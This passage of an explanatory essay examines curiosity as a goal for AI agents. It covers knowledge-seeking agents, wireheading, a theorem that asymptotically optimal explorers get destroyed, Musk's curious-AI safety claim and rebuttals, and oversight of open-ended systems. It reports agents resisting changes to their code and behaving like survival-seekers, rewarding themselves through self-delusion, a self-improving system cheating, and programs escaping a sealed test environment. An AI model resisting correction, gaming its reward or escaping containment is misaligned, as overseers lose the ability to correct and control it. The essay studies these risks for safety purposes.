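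This is probably the best argument for making knowledge an agent's goal. However, Ring and Orseau present it informally rather than as a theorem, and it depends on the agent having ideal abilities. An agent with limited computing power might not foresee what its own program would show, and could then reward itself with something like the encryption device. Their knowledge seeker is also the entropy-seeking kind, and they assume its world has no true randomness. If a box could draw on real coin tosses, the agent might choose to use it.

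Ring and Orseau then let the world read and change the agent's code. In a simplified case, the reward seeker already gives itself the greatest reward, and the only remaining threat is that something might alter it. It therefore behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive. The prediction seeker faces a worse choice, because it has to observe the real world to avoid danger but makes mistakes whenever it does. The knowledge seeker also has to protect itself, since an altered agent may stop learning. But survival alone doesn't meet its goal, so it keeps exploring, though more cautiously.

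Some researchers conclude that a knowledge seeker may be the best design for an artificial general intelligence because it behaves as its designers intended, by which they mean that it studies the real world instead of deceiving itself. But its goal does not include avoiding harm to what it studies, and it may resist people who want to change its code.

*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* defends another answer, which is to define the agent's goal in terms of its model of the world instead of its observations. An agent that wants a full food store would then gain nothing from falsely observing one, provided its model is accurate. As an example of an inaccurate model, the paper describes someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair. This approach works better for goals about food than for curiosity, because a curiosity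 measure scores the agent's own knowledge, so the designer can't define it only in terms of things outside the agent.

### Exploring until something breaks

Even an agent that never deceives itself can explore too much. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Marcus Hutter, 2021) considers agents that are guaranteed to be asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, including those that involve chance. This means that their performance eventually approaches the best that is still possible from wherever they have ended up. The paper proves that, under an assumption about the real environment, such an agent will with probability 1 end up destroyed or incapacitated.

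An agent might stop pressing a red button because it seems dangerous. In another possible world, everything up to now has been exactly the same, but the next press would bring the greatest possible reward forever. The agent can't tell which world it is in without pressing the button. If it never presses again, it misses that reward in the second world, so it isn't optimal in every environment. An agent that is optimal in every environment can therefore never entirely stop trying things it has given up on, though it can try them less and less often.

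If each press of the button has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving a thousand presses is at most about 1 in 23,000. As the number of presses grows without limit, that chance falls to zero. The agent escapes this only if it is incapacitated, which here roughly means unable to press the button. Confining the agent may keep it safe from the button, but would also prevent it from doing much else.

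The assumption is that the real environment offers no "heaven", a situation in which the agent can get close to the maximum reward forever. An agent there could stop exploring without losing anything. This assumption is reasonable for most environments, but it might fail if the agent could use something like the delusion box.

The theorem does not imply that every curious agent will destroy itself, because an agent can explore a great deal and then stop if its designer gives up the guarantee. Many researchers avoid the problem by assuming that an agent can recover from any mistake, which is true in most Atari games but not in a laboratory. The theorem also concerns endless time, so it can't be used to estimate how dangerous the first year will be.

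Cohen, Catt and Hutter propose that the agent explore through a mentor, such as a person who knows the environment. Their agent, Mentee, sometimes hands control to the mentor and watches what happens, with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn. They prove that Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor. In a simple simulated environment with a trap, it did better than both a weak mentor and existing agents with the stronger guarantee.

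The weaker guarantee is worth accepting when some mistakes are permanent, but it depends on the mentor avoiding those mistakes, and it limits what the agent can discover. Mentee can combine what it has seen in ways the mentor never thought of, but it explores only where the mentor would go. If the mentor would never press the red button, Mentee won't learn what the button does. That keeps Mentee safe if the button is a trap, but Mentee would also miss any invention that required pressing it.

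### Would a curious machine keep people around?

Elon Musk has suggested that unlimited curiosity might itself make an AI safe. In an April 2023 interview he said that an AI that cares about understanding the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humanity, because people are an interesting part of the universe. When he launched his AI company, xAI, that July, he argued that a "maximally curious" AI would favour humanity because a world with people is much more interesting than one without them, just as Earth is more interesting than Mars. He preferred this to programming an AI with morality, partly because somebody would have to decide whose morality to use.

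An AI that wanted to learn as much as possible, but wasn't sure what it would want to study later, would have a reason to keep people and their societies. They contain a lot of information that it couldn't easily recover after destroying them, much as someone who wants to learn shouldn't burn down a library before reading the books.

The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) that people may be more interesting than an empty planet without being the most interesting thing an AI could put there. He argued that an AI might also find people more interesting in conditions they would hate, and that if developers could reliably give an AI a goal as specific as curiosity, they could choose a better one. He preferred an AI that follows people's instructions, since this would let them correct mistakes.

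Alexander's first objection seems decisive against the measures discussed so far. The comparison with Mars shows only that people score higher than rocks, but an agent that maximises a score looks for whatever scores highest. If the measure is compression progress, a building full of encryption devices would probably score higher than a city.

The library argument also offers less protection than it seems to. Suppose an AI wanted to know what share of people would make a certain choice. A random sample of 10,000 would usually give an answer within about one percentage point, so the other eight billion would add very little. More detailed questions need larger samples, but an AI could keep recordings or simulations instead of living people. A person who loves books might want to preserve the library even after reading everything in it, but an agent that values only learning has no such reason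 and may have a better use for the space once it has learned what it can.

Musk's claim would be stronger if "interesting" meant what people find interesting, because most people care whether others are free and well. But the objective would then depend on human values, and a designer would again have to decide whose values to use. Nate Soares's argument also applies here, since an AI that investigates people only to further some other goal has no lasting reason to keep them.

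Musk has continued to promote curiosity, naming it in a November 2025 interview as one of the three most important qualities for AI, along with truth and beauty. xAI's safety plans use more ordinary tests. In August 2025 the company published a risk management framework that dealt with loss of control partly by measuring how often its models lie. It required them to give dishonest answers less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. That limit is lenient, but unlike a general appeal to curiosity, it lets people check whether a model has failed.

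### Keeping open-ended systems safe

*Unforeseen maximum* lists several ways to make strange results less likely. A designer could give the agent a narrow task, allow only plans similar to ones people have approved, have it imitate a person, or tell it to stop at a good enough result. The entry presents none of these as sufficient. For example, an agent that picks any plan worth at least 900,000 bits of compression progress might still pick the encryption device, because few other plans would reach that score.

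These restrictions are a particular problem for open-ended systems, which are meant to produce things that nobody foresaw. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020), Adrien Ecoffet, Jeff Clune and Joel Lehman argue that a search can become less creative as people control it more tightly. They ask whether anyone can direct such a search predictably without losing what makes it useful. They mostly offer a research programme, and suggest that researchers in artificial evolution could help because they have long experience of systems that surprise their makers.

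In *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* (2025), Ivaxi Sheth and colleagues argue that open-ended systems create risks that ordinary safety work has largely neglected. A system that keeps changing may move away from what its designers intended, and each new product can affect later ones. They call for safeguards and oversight that keep up with these changes.

Testing the system once isn't enough. Suppose each new version has a one in a thousand chance of a dangerous fault that the tests miss. A single version is probably fine, but the chance that none of 5,000 versions has such a fault is less than 1%. If the system keeps an archive of earlier versions and builds on them, later ones may inherit the fault.

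The Darwin Gödel Machine had some protection against this. Zhang and colleagues ran its agents in isolated environments with time limits and kept a record of which version came from which. The record helped them trace how the system had cheated. They could also use it to identify which descendants to remove, but only after somebody had noticed a fault.

People could have inspected every new version in the Darwin Gödel Machine's 80 rounds. But a person who spent one minute on each of the roughly one million programs that FunSearch typically tried would need about eight years of full-time work. It is more practical to let the search run freely in a sealed environment and have people inspect only what they intend to use outside it. This safeguard would fail if any uninspected program got out of the environment.
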